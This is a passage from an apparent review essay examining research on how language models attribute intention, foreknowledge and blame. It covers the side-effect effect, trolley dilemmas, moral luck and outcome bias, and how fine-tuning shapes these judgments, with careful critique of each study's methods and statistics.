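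These interventions are better evidence than the agreement scores that something inside the models makes their verdicts harsher or milder, but it is less clear that this is a representation of intention. Yu and colleagues took the hidden states from just before the verdict. Because people who act deliberately tend to deserve more blame, a probe for deliberate action could partly learn to detect that the model is about to answer "high", and pushing the state in that direction would then produce "high". Neither a random direction nor shuffled labels would reveal this problem, because neither is systematically related to the coming verdict. Removing what the five directions share should reduce the problem, since each could contain the same information about the verdict, but may not eliminate it.

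A further experiment partly addresses this worry. Yu and colleagues moved both the probes and the changes to the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The probes averaged 73.8% there, slightly better than the 71.1% just before the verdict. The changes still shifted judgments in the expected direction, but only in some models and layers, particularly in the Llamas. But a model may already lean towards a verdict when it finishes reading the question.

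Even a perfect probe would leave two important distinctions untested, because the labels are the same for a hunter who shoots his partner by accident and one who aims at him, and for a driver who knew his brakes were failing and one who didn't know but should have had them checked. Other studies vary intention and knowledge separately.

### Knowing a risk and being able to know it

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested models on stories about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, usually a kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the disease. The 12 models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, and seven of them ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. Hosseini and colleagues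 had each model answer as a study participant so they could compare its answers with those of people in earlier research.

People and models both held B responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. Models that reasoned at length also gave ratings close to people's for B's responsibility for developing the disease and for missing out on the kidney. Models that did not reason gave lower ratings on both.

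The agreement disappeared in a second set of stories, where respondents instead rated whether it was B's own fault that he or she did not receive the kidney. Both kinds of model gave much lower ratings than people did, while people made little distinction between being responsible and being at fault. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models' answers include the causal part of blame but tend to leave out the evaluation that normally goes with it.

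But answers about fault may depend on views about who should get the kidney. In the same stories, people chose patient A 67.6% of the time. Models with extended reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%, and most configurations nearly always preferred to decide at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, models gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that deciding on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair, and people gave 3.9. Someone who thinks the kidney should be allocated at random has a good reason to deny that B is at fault for not getting it, even if B is entirely to blame for the disease. The low ratings for fault may therefore come more from a view about fair treatment than from a reluctance to blame. Asking whether the disease was B's fault would help to separate the two.

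The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Hosseini and colleagues examined cases in which a model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In most of these cases, the reasoning described B as responsible but gave fairness or equal treatment as a reason to disregard that responsibility.

The second set of stories also varied what B knew. In one version, B knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. In another, B did not know but could easily have found out, and most people in the community knew of the risk. In the last, B did not know and could not easily have found out, and most people in the community did not know either. These stories separate the two kinds of foreknowledge that SAB-Bench combines, and add a case of ignorance that was hard to avoid.

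People's ratings hardly changed across the three versions. Models rated B's responsibility and fault about the same whether B knew the risk or could easily have known it, but much lower when B had no easy access to the information. Their choice of who got the kidney followed the same pattern. Models without extended reasoning gave it to A in 37.4% of cases when B had known the risk, and in 12.6% when B could not easily have known. When someone had falsely told B that the behaviour was safe, models answered much as they did when B had no access to information, and it hardly mattered whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent.

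These models excused ignorance only when the patient could not easily have avoided it, which is close to the ordinary idea of negligence. However, criminal law usually treats causing harm knowingly as worse than causing it negligently, and the models barely distinguished the two. If other models are similar, a single label for both "knew" and "should have known" may lose less information about their judgments than about a legal expert's.

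People gave surprisingly little weight to B's knowledge, given how much Grace's beliefs about the powder matter to them. Perhaps they didn't believe that a smoker or heavy drinker could be unaware of the danger, whatever the story said. The cases also differ in who suffers, since B's habits mainly harm B. The models aren't obviously wrong to differ from people here, because many people would accept on reflection that someone who couldn't have learned about a risk is less to blame for taking it.

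Another comparison suggests that the models' judgments depended on the details of the stories. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the kidney with lung cancer treatment, where smoking contributes to the disease, and with hip replacement, where it only complicates recovery from surgery. Models judged smokers much less responsible for the hip condition, as expected if the judgments reflected what the smoking had caused and not just disapproval of it.

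### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Aiming at a harm is different from knowing about it. Researchers have tested this distinction mainly with dilemmas in which someone harms one person to help others. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Diverting it onto a side track kills one person as a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley uses his body as a means, because the plan fails without him. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man.

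Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people for a yes-or-no answer to each. Experts recorded which features each dilemma had, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The measured effect of this feature is a simple difference:

effect = average "yes" rate when the harm is a side effect − average "yes" rate when it is a means.

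If a model found an act permissible in 60% of answers when the harm was a side effect and 45% when it was a means, the effect would be 15 percentage points. People approved more often when the harm was a side effect, but none of the models, including GPT-4 and the first version of Claude, showed a clear preference. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did share people's reluctance to approve of harm that requires personal force, such as pushing someone.

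The result is weaker than it looks because the dilemmas were not matched. Those in which the harm is a means may also involve more deaths than those in which it is a side effect, or may threaten the agent's own life. Averaging over 62 stories removes only some of these differences, and the rest could easily mask a modest effect.

A year later, in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built matched stories from diagrams of cause and effect. In one diagram, the action causes the harm and the harm leads to the good result, so the harm is a means. In the other, the action causes both separately, so the harm is a side effect. GPT-4 filled in the people and events for 50 scenarios, each with eight versions. The versions also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent acted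 or failed to intervene. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but residents will temporarily lose a place they love.

Fränken and colleagues first had 80 people rate how good or bad the results were, to check that mild harms came with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. These ratings did not clearly differ between stories where the harm was a means and stories where it was a side effect. They then gave 100 people ten scenarios with mild harms, because severe harms had masked other effects in earlier work. People rated an act as slightly less permissible when the harm was a means (a difference of 0.09) and the harm as more intended (0.19). Whether the harm was avoidable made a larger difference (0.24 for permissibility and 0.33 for intention). GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern for means and for avoidable harm.

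So the distinction appeared to affect GPT-4's judgments in only one of the two studies. The matched stories are the better test, since they hold the harm roughly constant, but the stories about means contain the phrase "as a means to", which directly identifies the kind of case. GPT-4 may have been responding to that phrase rather than to the distinction. It also failed to distinguish means from side effects reliably when it was writing the stories, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two kinds separately and supervise that stage.

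Newer models treat the trolley cases very differently, but it is hard to say which difference between the cases explains this. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, with and without instructions about which moral rules should come first. In the switch case, all ten models diverted the trolley in more than 90% of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten refused to push the man in more than half of the runs, even when told to minimise the number of people harmed. The models were also very unwilling to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat, or to kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five others.

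In all four cases one person dies to save five, so the models were not simply counting lives. But the cases differ in more than whether the death is a means or a side effect. The footbridge and lifeboat cases require the agent to touch the victim, and the transplant requires a surgeon to cut someone open. All three acts also sound more like violent crimes than pulling a lever does. MoCa gives some reason to suspect that physical contact matters, since GPT-4 and ChatGPT responded there to personal force but not clearly to whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Singh and colleagues think safety training taught the models to avoid answers that resemble harm, which is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked the training.

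Their experiment also measured what a model would do, not how much it would blame someone else for doing it. A model might choose not to push the man and still assign little blame to a bystander who did. In addition, Singh and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a choice to do nothing. This makes little difference for most models, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 19.0% of prompts, so some of its apparent choices to let people die may have been refusals to answer.

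A better test would separate using a person as a means from physically touching him. For example, a bystander could pull a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops the large man in front of the trolley. The bystander never touches the man but still needs his body to stop the trolley. If a model blames the bystander about as much as it would for pushing the man, it is responding to the use of a person as a means. If it blames the bystander no more than someone who diverts the trolley, it is responding to the physical contact in the pushing case.

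## Do models blame people more when chance turns out badly?

To measure how luck affects blame, a researcher must keep everything about the agent the same and change only what happens afterwards. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reported ten experiments of this kind with 2,043 people. Almeida and colleagues repeated two of them with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat and Gemini Pro.

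### A farm beside a river

Ms Russel grows strawberries and houses her pickers in lodgings near a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she took precautions against flooding. This year she believes no flood will come, so she spends the money on the lodgings' kitchens instead. In one ending, the river stays low all season and the pickers are happy with their kitchens. In the other, an unforeseen downpour floods the lodgings within hours, injures several pickers and kills a worker and his two children.

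People then answered six questions:

- How likely was a flood this year from an objective point of view, from 0 to 100?
- How good were Ms Russel's reasons for believing that there would be no flood? (This scale also ran from 0 to 100, and Kneer and Skoczeń reversed it, so that a higher number means that she had more reason to expect one.)
- Was she aware of a substantial risk of a flood? This was the measure of recklessness.
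- Should she have been aware of one? This was the measure of negligence.
- How blameworthy is she for not installing the flood protection?
- How much punishment does she deserve for it?

The last four scales ran from 1 to 7. In law, recklessness also requires that the risk was unjustified, so the third question covers only part of the legal definition. A higher answer to that question means the flood changed people's view of what Ms Russel knew.

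In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending, and all six ratings were higher after the flood. The gap was about 1.3 points for blame and 2 points for punishment.

In another experiment, 175 people answered the two probability questions before they learned the ending and all six questions afterwards. The early estimates were similar in both groups. After the ending, those who had read about the flood gave higher ratings on every question except recklessness. The gap was about 1 point for blame and 1.35 points for punishment. Estimating the probabilities first therefore did little to reduce the effect of the outcome. The gaps were smaller than in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

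The endings are not perfectly matched. The dry ending mentions that the river's water supply was low all season, which is some reason to think a flood was never likely. This detail, rather than hindsight, may explain part of the difference in estimated risk. But the other ending describes a downpour that nobody saw coming, yet people who read it were more inclined to think Ms Russel should have been aware of the risk.

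Another 84 people read both endings side by side, one about Ms Russel and the other about a Ms Miller, and rated both women. Their estimates of objective probability no longer differed significantly between the endings. The effect size for blame fell from 0.70 in the first experiment to 0.49, and for punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. Most people blamed the two women equally, so a minority produced the remaining gap in blame, but only 49% gave them equal punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń found the same difference between blame and punishment with a second story, in which a driver tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection. When people saw both endings, 86% blamed the lucky and the unlucky driver equally, but only 48% would punish them equally.

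Even mentioning the other ending reduces the effect of the outcome on people's judgments. In one experiment, people read that the season could end either way and then learned which ending had happened. The effect on blame fell from 0.94 to 0.48, and the effect on punishment fell from 1.22 to 0.44.

### Four models judge one ending

Almeida and colleagues first used the version with early estimates. In each run, the model estimated the risk of a flood, then received one of the two endings and a record of its estimates, and answered the six questions in a single list. Out of 100 runs for each model, GPT-4 gave 99 usable responses, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. The other responses contained too many numbers, too few or none. When a question used the seven-point scale, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes answered with a number between 10 and 70, which the researchers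 converted to that scale.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings after the flood on all six questions. Their effect sizes ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest effect in people was 0.83, for punishment. The three models also rated Ms Russel more reckless after the flood, but people in this version of the experiment did not clearly do so.

Gemini Pro was different. Learning about the flood raised both of its probability ratings, with effect sizes of 3.00 and 2.70, but did not significantly change its ratings of recklessness, negligence, blame or punishment. This is weak evidence that the model ignored luck when it assigned blame, because with about 14 runs for each ending, an effect on blame as large as the one in people would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten.

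Llama 2's estimates of the risk already differed between the two groups of runs before the model had read either ending, with an effect size of 0.60, so the ending could not have directly caused the difference. It may be chance, or it may come from the missing responses. If Llama 2 failed to give a usable list more often after one ending than after the other, the remaining runs would no longer be comparable. Either way, some of the later gap in its ratings may have existed from the start.

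### Effect sizes and points on the scale

The models' effect sizes are several times as large as people's partly because the models' answers varied so little, so they overstate how much more sensitive to luck the models are. If the flood raises blame by one point, Cohen's d is 0.67 when the standard deviation of the answers is 1.5, but 3.3 when it is 0.3.

In this experiment the average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people, so the same gap in points gives a d nearly twice as large for a typical model. This difference in spread alone would raise the largest human effect from 0.83 to about 1.5, just above the smallest effect in the three models. The bigger effects require either a larger gap in points or answers that varied even less than the models' average.

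Almeida and colleagues show the average ratings in a graph, and the effect sizes they give in the text help estimate the gap between them. For Claude 2.1, the effect size for blame was 4.47. That would mean a gap of 3.9 points if its answers had the average spread for models, or 1.3 points if their standard deviation were 0.3. The gap would be smaller than the human gap of about 1 point only if the standard deviation were below about 0.23, as it would be if 19 runs in 20 gave the same number and the rest were one point away. So Claude 2.1 probably reacted more strongly than people in points as well, but the difference could be small or large.

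Another of their tests compares the gaps in points, without dividing by the spread. The effect of the ending differed significantly among people and the four models on all six questions. This rules out that they all had the same gap and differed only in spread. However, the test includes Gemini Pro, whose blame hardly depended on the ending, so it does not show that each of the other three models had a larger gap than people.

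### Four models judge both endings

In each run of the second experiment, the model read both endings and gave 12 ratings, six for each woman. GPT-4 gave 99 usable responses, Llama 2 gave 90, Claude 2.1 gave 86 and Gemini Pro gave 27.

GPT-4 now treated the two women as equally reckless and equally negligent, and neither probability rating differed significantly between them. It still gave more blame and punishment to the woman whose lodgings flooded. People also did this on average, but most people blamed the women equally, whereas GPT-4 blamed the unlucky woman more in nearly every run. The reported test statistics for blame and punishment are above 35.9. In a paired test with 99 runs, this means that the average gap was at least 3.6 times its standard deviation, so GPT-4 must have given the unlucky woman a higher rating in more than nine runs in ten. The test statistics don't show how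 large the gap was, because a model that always added one point would also produce a very high statistic.

GPT-4 put the objective chance of a flood at 50% for both women in all 99 runs. The story gives little reason to choose 50%, so the model may have given that number only because it had no estimate. Its ratings for recklessness and negligence are better evidence that it recognised the women's situations as the same.

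The table of effect sizes shows that Claude 2.1's judgments moved in two directions. The columns for people and for Claude 2.1 when each saw one ending both come from the version with early estimates.

| | People, one ending | People, both endings | Claude 2.1, one ending | Claude 2.1, both endings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her reason to expect a flood | 0.49 | 0.26 or less | 5.97 | 1.76 |
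| Recklessness | 0.12 | 0.26 or less | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 0.26 | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 0.56 | 0.49 | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Seeing both endings reduced the effect on Claude 2.1's judgments of what Ms Russel knew or should have known, but increased it for blame and punishment. Llama 2's effects grew on every question except the one about her reasons for belief. For Gemini Pro, none of the six differences was significant, though there were again very few runs.

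Effect sizes from the two experiments are only roughly comparable, because a paired comparison can use the spread of the differences as its divisor. Also, only the first experiment asked for estimates before the ending. In people, early estimates tend to reduce the effect of the outcome slightly, so leaving them out of the second experiment should have increased it. The omission could therefore explain part of the increase in Llama 2, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 changed their ratings of negligence less when they saw both endings.

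Almeida and colleagues report correlations between the models' average ratings and people's in this second experiment that range from 0.82 for Llama 2 to 0.96 for GPT-4. These figures probably overstate the agreement. People's ratings had an average standard deviation of 9.99, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, so the researchers must have left the probability ratings on their scale from 0 to 100. If the correlations mix the scales in the same way, any model that gives probabilities in the tens and blame between 1 and 7 will correlate strongly with people, however it rates the unlucky woman. Gemini Pro's correlation was 0.95, although it showed no significant outcome effect on any question.

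### Two routes from outcome to blame

A bad outcome can raise blame indirectly, through hindsight, by making the flood seem likelier and Ms Russel more negligent. It can also raise blame directly, if someone thinks the risk and negligence were the same in both endings but still blames her more because people died.

Statisticians separate the routes with a mediation analysis. In its simplest form,

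total effect = direct effect + a × b,

where a is how much the flood raises the rating of negligence, and b is how much one extra point of negligence raises blame when the ending stays the same. Suppose that the flood raises negligence by 0.8 points, and that each point of negligence adds 0.5 points of blame. The indirect route then contributes 0.4 points. If blame rises by 1 point in total, the remaining 0.6 is direct.

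Kneer and Skoczeń applied a version of this to the people who had read one ending without making early estimates. Most of the effect on blame came through people's judgments of what Ms Russel had reason to expect and whether she was negligent, and the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. Only about a third of the effect on punishment was indirect, leaving a direct effect of about 1.3 of the 2 points. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) had also traced the effect on moral judgments to negligence and estimates of probability.

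Other studies of people found a similar division between blame and punishment. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that people blamed agents more for accidents with worse outcomes, mostly because they judged those agents to be more negligent. The outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment. In *They should have known better*, people judged a driver, and the outcome affected blame only slightly, mostly by changing how negligent the driver seemed. Most people punished the driver heavily only when the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad.

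Mediation analysis cannot show which judgment came first here, because people rated probability, negligence and blame after they knew the ending. Someone who is angry about the deaths may blame Ms Russel and then call her negligent to justify it, and the statistics could look much the same as if the negligence judgment had come first.

Fixing the risk separates the routes better. In another experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń told 169 people that the case had gone to court and that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The ending no longer had a significant effect on ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence, but it still affected blame (effect size 0.38) and punishment (0.63). More than half of the participants rated the risk above 5% despite the expert, but those who read about the flood were not clearly more likely to do so. So the outcome seems to have a small direct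 effect on people's blame, which the mediation analysis had missed.

Almeida and colleagues did not report a mediation analysis for the models. When GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 were shown one ending, their ratings of risk, negligence and blame rose together, which fits either route or both. As in the chairman case, earlier answers may also have influenced later ones, because each model rated risk before blame.

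The experiment with both endings is more informative, because GPT-4 rated the women equally negligent and still blamed the unlucky one more. A changed estimate of negligence cannot explain that difference. The model probably did not give different numbers merely because the questionnaire asked about two people, since it gave them similar numbers on the first four questions. Hindsight may well have contributed when GPT-4 saw only one ending, but the outcome also directly affected how much blame it assigned. Whether that is an error depends on whether luck can properly affect how much blame someone deserves.

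Both routes still operated in Claude 2.1. Its negligence ratings for the women differed less than before, but they still differed, and the effect on blame grew. In Gemini Pro, the indirect route seems to have been incomplete when the model was shown only one ending, because a higher estimate of risk did not lead to a significantly higher rating of negligence.

### Newer models and decisions that fail by chance

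The models in these experiments date from 2023 and were told to give numbers without explaining their reasoning. A current model that reasons at length might notice that nobody foresaw the downpour, or it might find reasons why Ms Russel should have. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a review of research on how outcomes affect models' judgments, still relies on Almeida and colleagues for judgments of legal responsibility and mentions no repetition on newer models. It does cite a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which seeing a complete clinical timeline shifted models' judgments in ways that suggest hindsight.

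Nakayashiki's own experiment tested 11 current models for outcome bias, the related mistake of judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It measured choices, not blame. The experiment used 256 versions of routine office and computing tasks, such as sending invoices, in which an agent could use either of two tools. A log of between 180 and 365 earlier runs showed that one tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

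The model first read an account of a previous run, in which an agent had used one of the tools and had been randomly assigned to succeed or fail. It then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. A single failure should hardly matter. If the better tool has worked in 255 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 85% to 84.7%.

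After the better tool failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they read a lesson that the same model had written about the failure. When they read an irrelevant note instead, they switched in only 0.4% of cases, although they still knew that the tool had just failed. Knowing about the failure therefore had almost no effect without the lesson. Lessons about a lucky success of the worse tool did not noticeably increase its use.

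Some of these switches may have been reasonable. The lesson raised the use of the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points in the half of the versions where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half, where a recent failure could signal a continuing fault, the increase was 18.1 points. The smaller figure is the better measure of error. The dry ending of the flood story raises a similar difficulty, because an outcome can be evidence about the risk as well as a matter of luck.

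The effect also varied considerably between models. It appeared in six (Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Mistral Large 4) and reached 35 percentage points in one. For three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the analysis put the effect below 10 points. Each model read only its own lessons, so the difference could come from how the models wrote the lessons or how they used them. Nakayashiki left the reasoning settings at each provider's default, so the experiment does not compare the same model with and without extended reasoning.

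The instructions for writing the lesson made a large difference too. After a failure, the standard instruction was to provide recovery procedures, which encouraged the model to recommend a change even when the decision had been sound. The rate of switching fell from 11.6% to 7.5% with three added sentences instructing the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand. It fell to 3.1% with a single instruction that covered both successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

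## Does fine-tuning create the side-effect effect?

Every model that called the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional had been fine-tuned, so these models' answers cannot show whether the asymmetry came from pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. They conclude that models learn the side-effect effect during fine-tuning, and that it is located in a small set of layers where a researcher can switch it off.

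### Eighty stories, before and after

The stories come from Ngo and colleagues' earlier research on people. Forty have a harmful side effect and forty have a helpful one. In one of the harmful stories, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring at all. The model reads the story, then rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

Each model rated all 80 stories 283 times, because Ngo and colleagues had tested 283 people. The temperature varied at random between 0.85 and 1.15 to imitate differences among people. The size of the effect is

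gap = average rating of harmful side effects − average rating of helpful side effects.

The table shows the averages for all six models. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| | Base: harmful | Base: helpful | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: helpful | Fine-tuned: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
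| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap between the intentionality ratings of harmful and helpful side effects in all six models. Five of them, including the three in the main comparison (Llama 8B, Mistral and Gemma 9B), rated both kinds as more intentional after fine-tuning, but the ratings of harmful side effects rose more. Mistral's average rose by 2.84 points for helpful side effects and 4.45 points for harmful ones. Fine-tuning lowered the rating of helpful side effects only in Gemma 27B.

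For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues use a study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories. They gave harmful side effects an average of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. With so few people, the margin of error is probably about half a point either way, and the other 60 stories might have produced a different gap. Still, compared with the human gap, the gap is only about half as large in the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models and nearly twice as large in Gemma 27B.

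Raimondi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces a larger effect in larger models. This fits the three Gemma models but not the two Llamas, whose gaps are almost the same. Between Gemma 9B and 27B, the whole increase in the gap comes from the helpful stories, since both models rated the harmful ones close to 10.

### What a base model's flat ratings mean

The base models gave harmful and helpful side effects nearly the same ratings, all between about 3.5 and 5.6. They may really have treated the two alike, or they may not have been doing the task. Given a story, a question and the word "Answer:", a base model can continue with a plausible number that has little to do with the story.

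A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a base model's rating depends on the story in a fraction q of its answers and is arbitrary in the rest. Then

measured gap = q × underlying gap.

If the base Llama 8B had the same underlying gap as its fine-tuned version, 1.60, a q of 15% would produce its measured gap of 0.24. The arbitrary ratings would then have to average 5.1, close to the average of 5 for numbers picked at random from 0 to 10. The explanation works less well for Mistral. Its q would have to be below 4%, so almost all its ratings would be arbitrary, and those ratings would also have to skew low, averaging 3.4.

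The published standard deviations are hard to interpret, which limits their use in telling arbitrary ratings from considered ones. Raimondi and colleagues describe them as the spread of the averages from the 283 runs. Single ratings picked at random from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3.16, so averages of 40 such ratings would have a standard deviation of 3.16/√40, or 0.5. The base Llama 8B's figure is 0.62, which looks like random answering. But the fine-tuned Gemma 27B's figure for helpful stories is 1.76, and averages of 40 independent ratings with a mean of 3.76 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.77. Either the ratings within a run were correlated or the figures measure something other than the spread of run averages.

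Easy questions would be a better check. If a base model rated a planned murder as several points more intentional than a pure accident but rated harmful and helpful side effects alike, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacked the asymmetry. Raimondi and colleagues report no such comparison.

The reported statistics suggest that the base models' ratings were not all noise. The gap was significantly larger in the base Gemma 9B than in the base Llama 8B, and larger in Llama than in Mistral. Purely arbitrary ratings would have produced gaps near zero in all three, so at least one base model seems to have already had a faint side-effect effect, which fine-tuning made several times larger.

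Earlier work on other biases ran into the same difficulty. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that base models often generated more questions instead of answering the one they were given. It therefore compared the probabilities that a base model gave to each possible answer, and corrected for any answer that the model favoured regardless of the question. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts, used two measures to avoid penalising base models for failing to produce a particular format. Raimondi and colleagues could likewise have measured the probability of each number from 0 to 10, although this would not help if the model had not connected the number with the question.

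Examples of the format can also change a base model's answers. *Instructed to Bias* measures several biases, including the certainty effect, which is the tendency to prefer a sure prize to a risky one that is worth more on average. The score is the share of answers that choose the prize when it is sure minus the share that choose it when both prizes are risky. The base Mistral model scored 0.03, and its fine-tuned version scored 0.29. When the prompt began with a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, the base model's score rose to 0.31. The base model already had some form of the bias, but the question alone did not bring it out. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so a low score can be due to either the model or the prompt.

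### Replacing the state at one layer

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for harmful stories and for helpful stories, then measured how far apart the two averages were. The differences were small throughout the base models and much larger in the fine-tuned models, mainly in the middle and later layers.

They take the small differences as a sign that base models have little or no sensitivity to whether a side effect is good or bad. But other research has found moral information in base models, including the same Llama 8B. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models and their fine-tuned versions. For each of five moral concerns, such as care and fairness, they computed a direction in the hidden states by subtracting the average state for other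 stories from the average state for stories about that concern. They then tested whether Reddit posts fell along these directions as human labels predicted. The structure they found was already present after pretraining, and later training selectively changed it.

A model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers, so fine-tuning may only have made the rating depend on moral information that the base model already had. That would be a smaller change than teaching the model to tell good side effects from bad ones.

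To test whether particular layers produce the effect, Raimondi and colleagues used a method they call layer patching:

1. They ran a story through the base model and saved its hidden state after one layer.
2. They ran the same story through the fine-tuned model and replaced its hidden state at that layer with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers of the fine-tuned model continued from the replacement and produced a rating.
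4. They repeated this for every story, calculated the gap, and then did the same at every other layer.

Replacing the state at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the effect returns once the replacement stops.

This is weaker evidence for a "critical layer" than it appears. Each layer of these models adds its output to what earlier layers have produced, so the hidden state after layer l is

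h(l) = e + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(l),

where e represents the input text and u(k) is what layer k adds. Replacing h(l) discards everything that the first l fine-tuned layers computed, and not only the contribution of layer l. A patch at layer 20 removes the work of 20 fine-tuned layers. A patch at the last layer leaves the fine-tuned model with nothing to do except turn the base model's final state into a token. Its ratings should then resemble the base model's, and the gap should shrink even if every layer had contributed equally to the effect.

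To test a single layer, a researcher could replace only that layer's contribution, u(l). A researcher could also patch in the opposite direction, putting the fine-tuned state into the base model. If the gap then appeared, the layers up to that point would be enough to produce it.

The patched gaps are also smaller than those of the base models, which were 0.24 for Llama and 0.51 for Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues report the lowest gap from any layer, and the lowest of dozens of measurements can be close to zero partly by chance. They do not give the average ratings behind the patched gaps, and a model that had stopped responding to the stories and rated them all 5 would also have a gap of zero.

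To check that patching did no wider damage, they ran four standard benchmarks. The average score changed by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points compared with the fine-tuned models. But base and fine-tuned models get fairly similar scores on two of the benchmarks, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), so a patch could undo much of the fine-tuning without changing those scores much. The other two, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), are more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

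| | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 9B, MMLU | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 9B, TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |

On MMLU, all three patched models scored close to their base versions. Compared with the fine-tuned versions, this was a drop for Llama and Gemma but a gain for Mistral, which fine-tuning had made worse. On TruthfulQA, the patched Llama kept nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning, Gemma kept about two-thirds and Mistral about a quarter. The patch therefore undid a good deal more than the side-effect effect, especially in Mistral, though it did not turn the fine-tuned models fully back into base models. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model still follows instructions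 or rates other moral cases sensibly.

### Which stage of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually has two stages, and Llama 2 Chat went through both. The first is instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), which trains the model on sample answers. The second is preference training, which can use reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, without training a separate model to supply the reward.

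Raimondi and colleagues compared base models only with finished releases, so their results do not show which stage of fine-tuning enlarged the gap. However, Itzhak and colleagues describe the fine-tuned Mistral model as the product of instruction tuning alone. If that is also true of the version that rated the 80 stories, Mistral's gap rose from 0.06 to 1.67 without any preference training.

*Instructed to Bias* was an early attempt to separate the effects of different fine-tuning stages. OpenAI's base model DaVinci scored 0.00 for the certainty effect. The score was 0.24 for DaVinci-002, which had instruction tuning, and 0.67 for DaVinci-003, which also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each stage seemed to add to the bias, but OpenAI never published exactly how the models differed, so other changes could be responsible.

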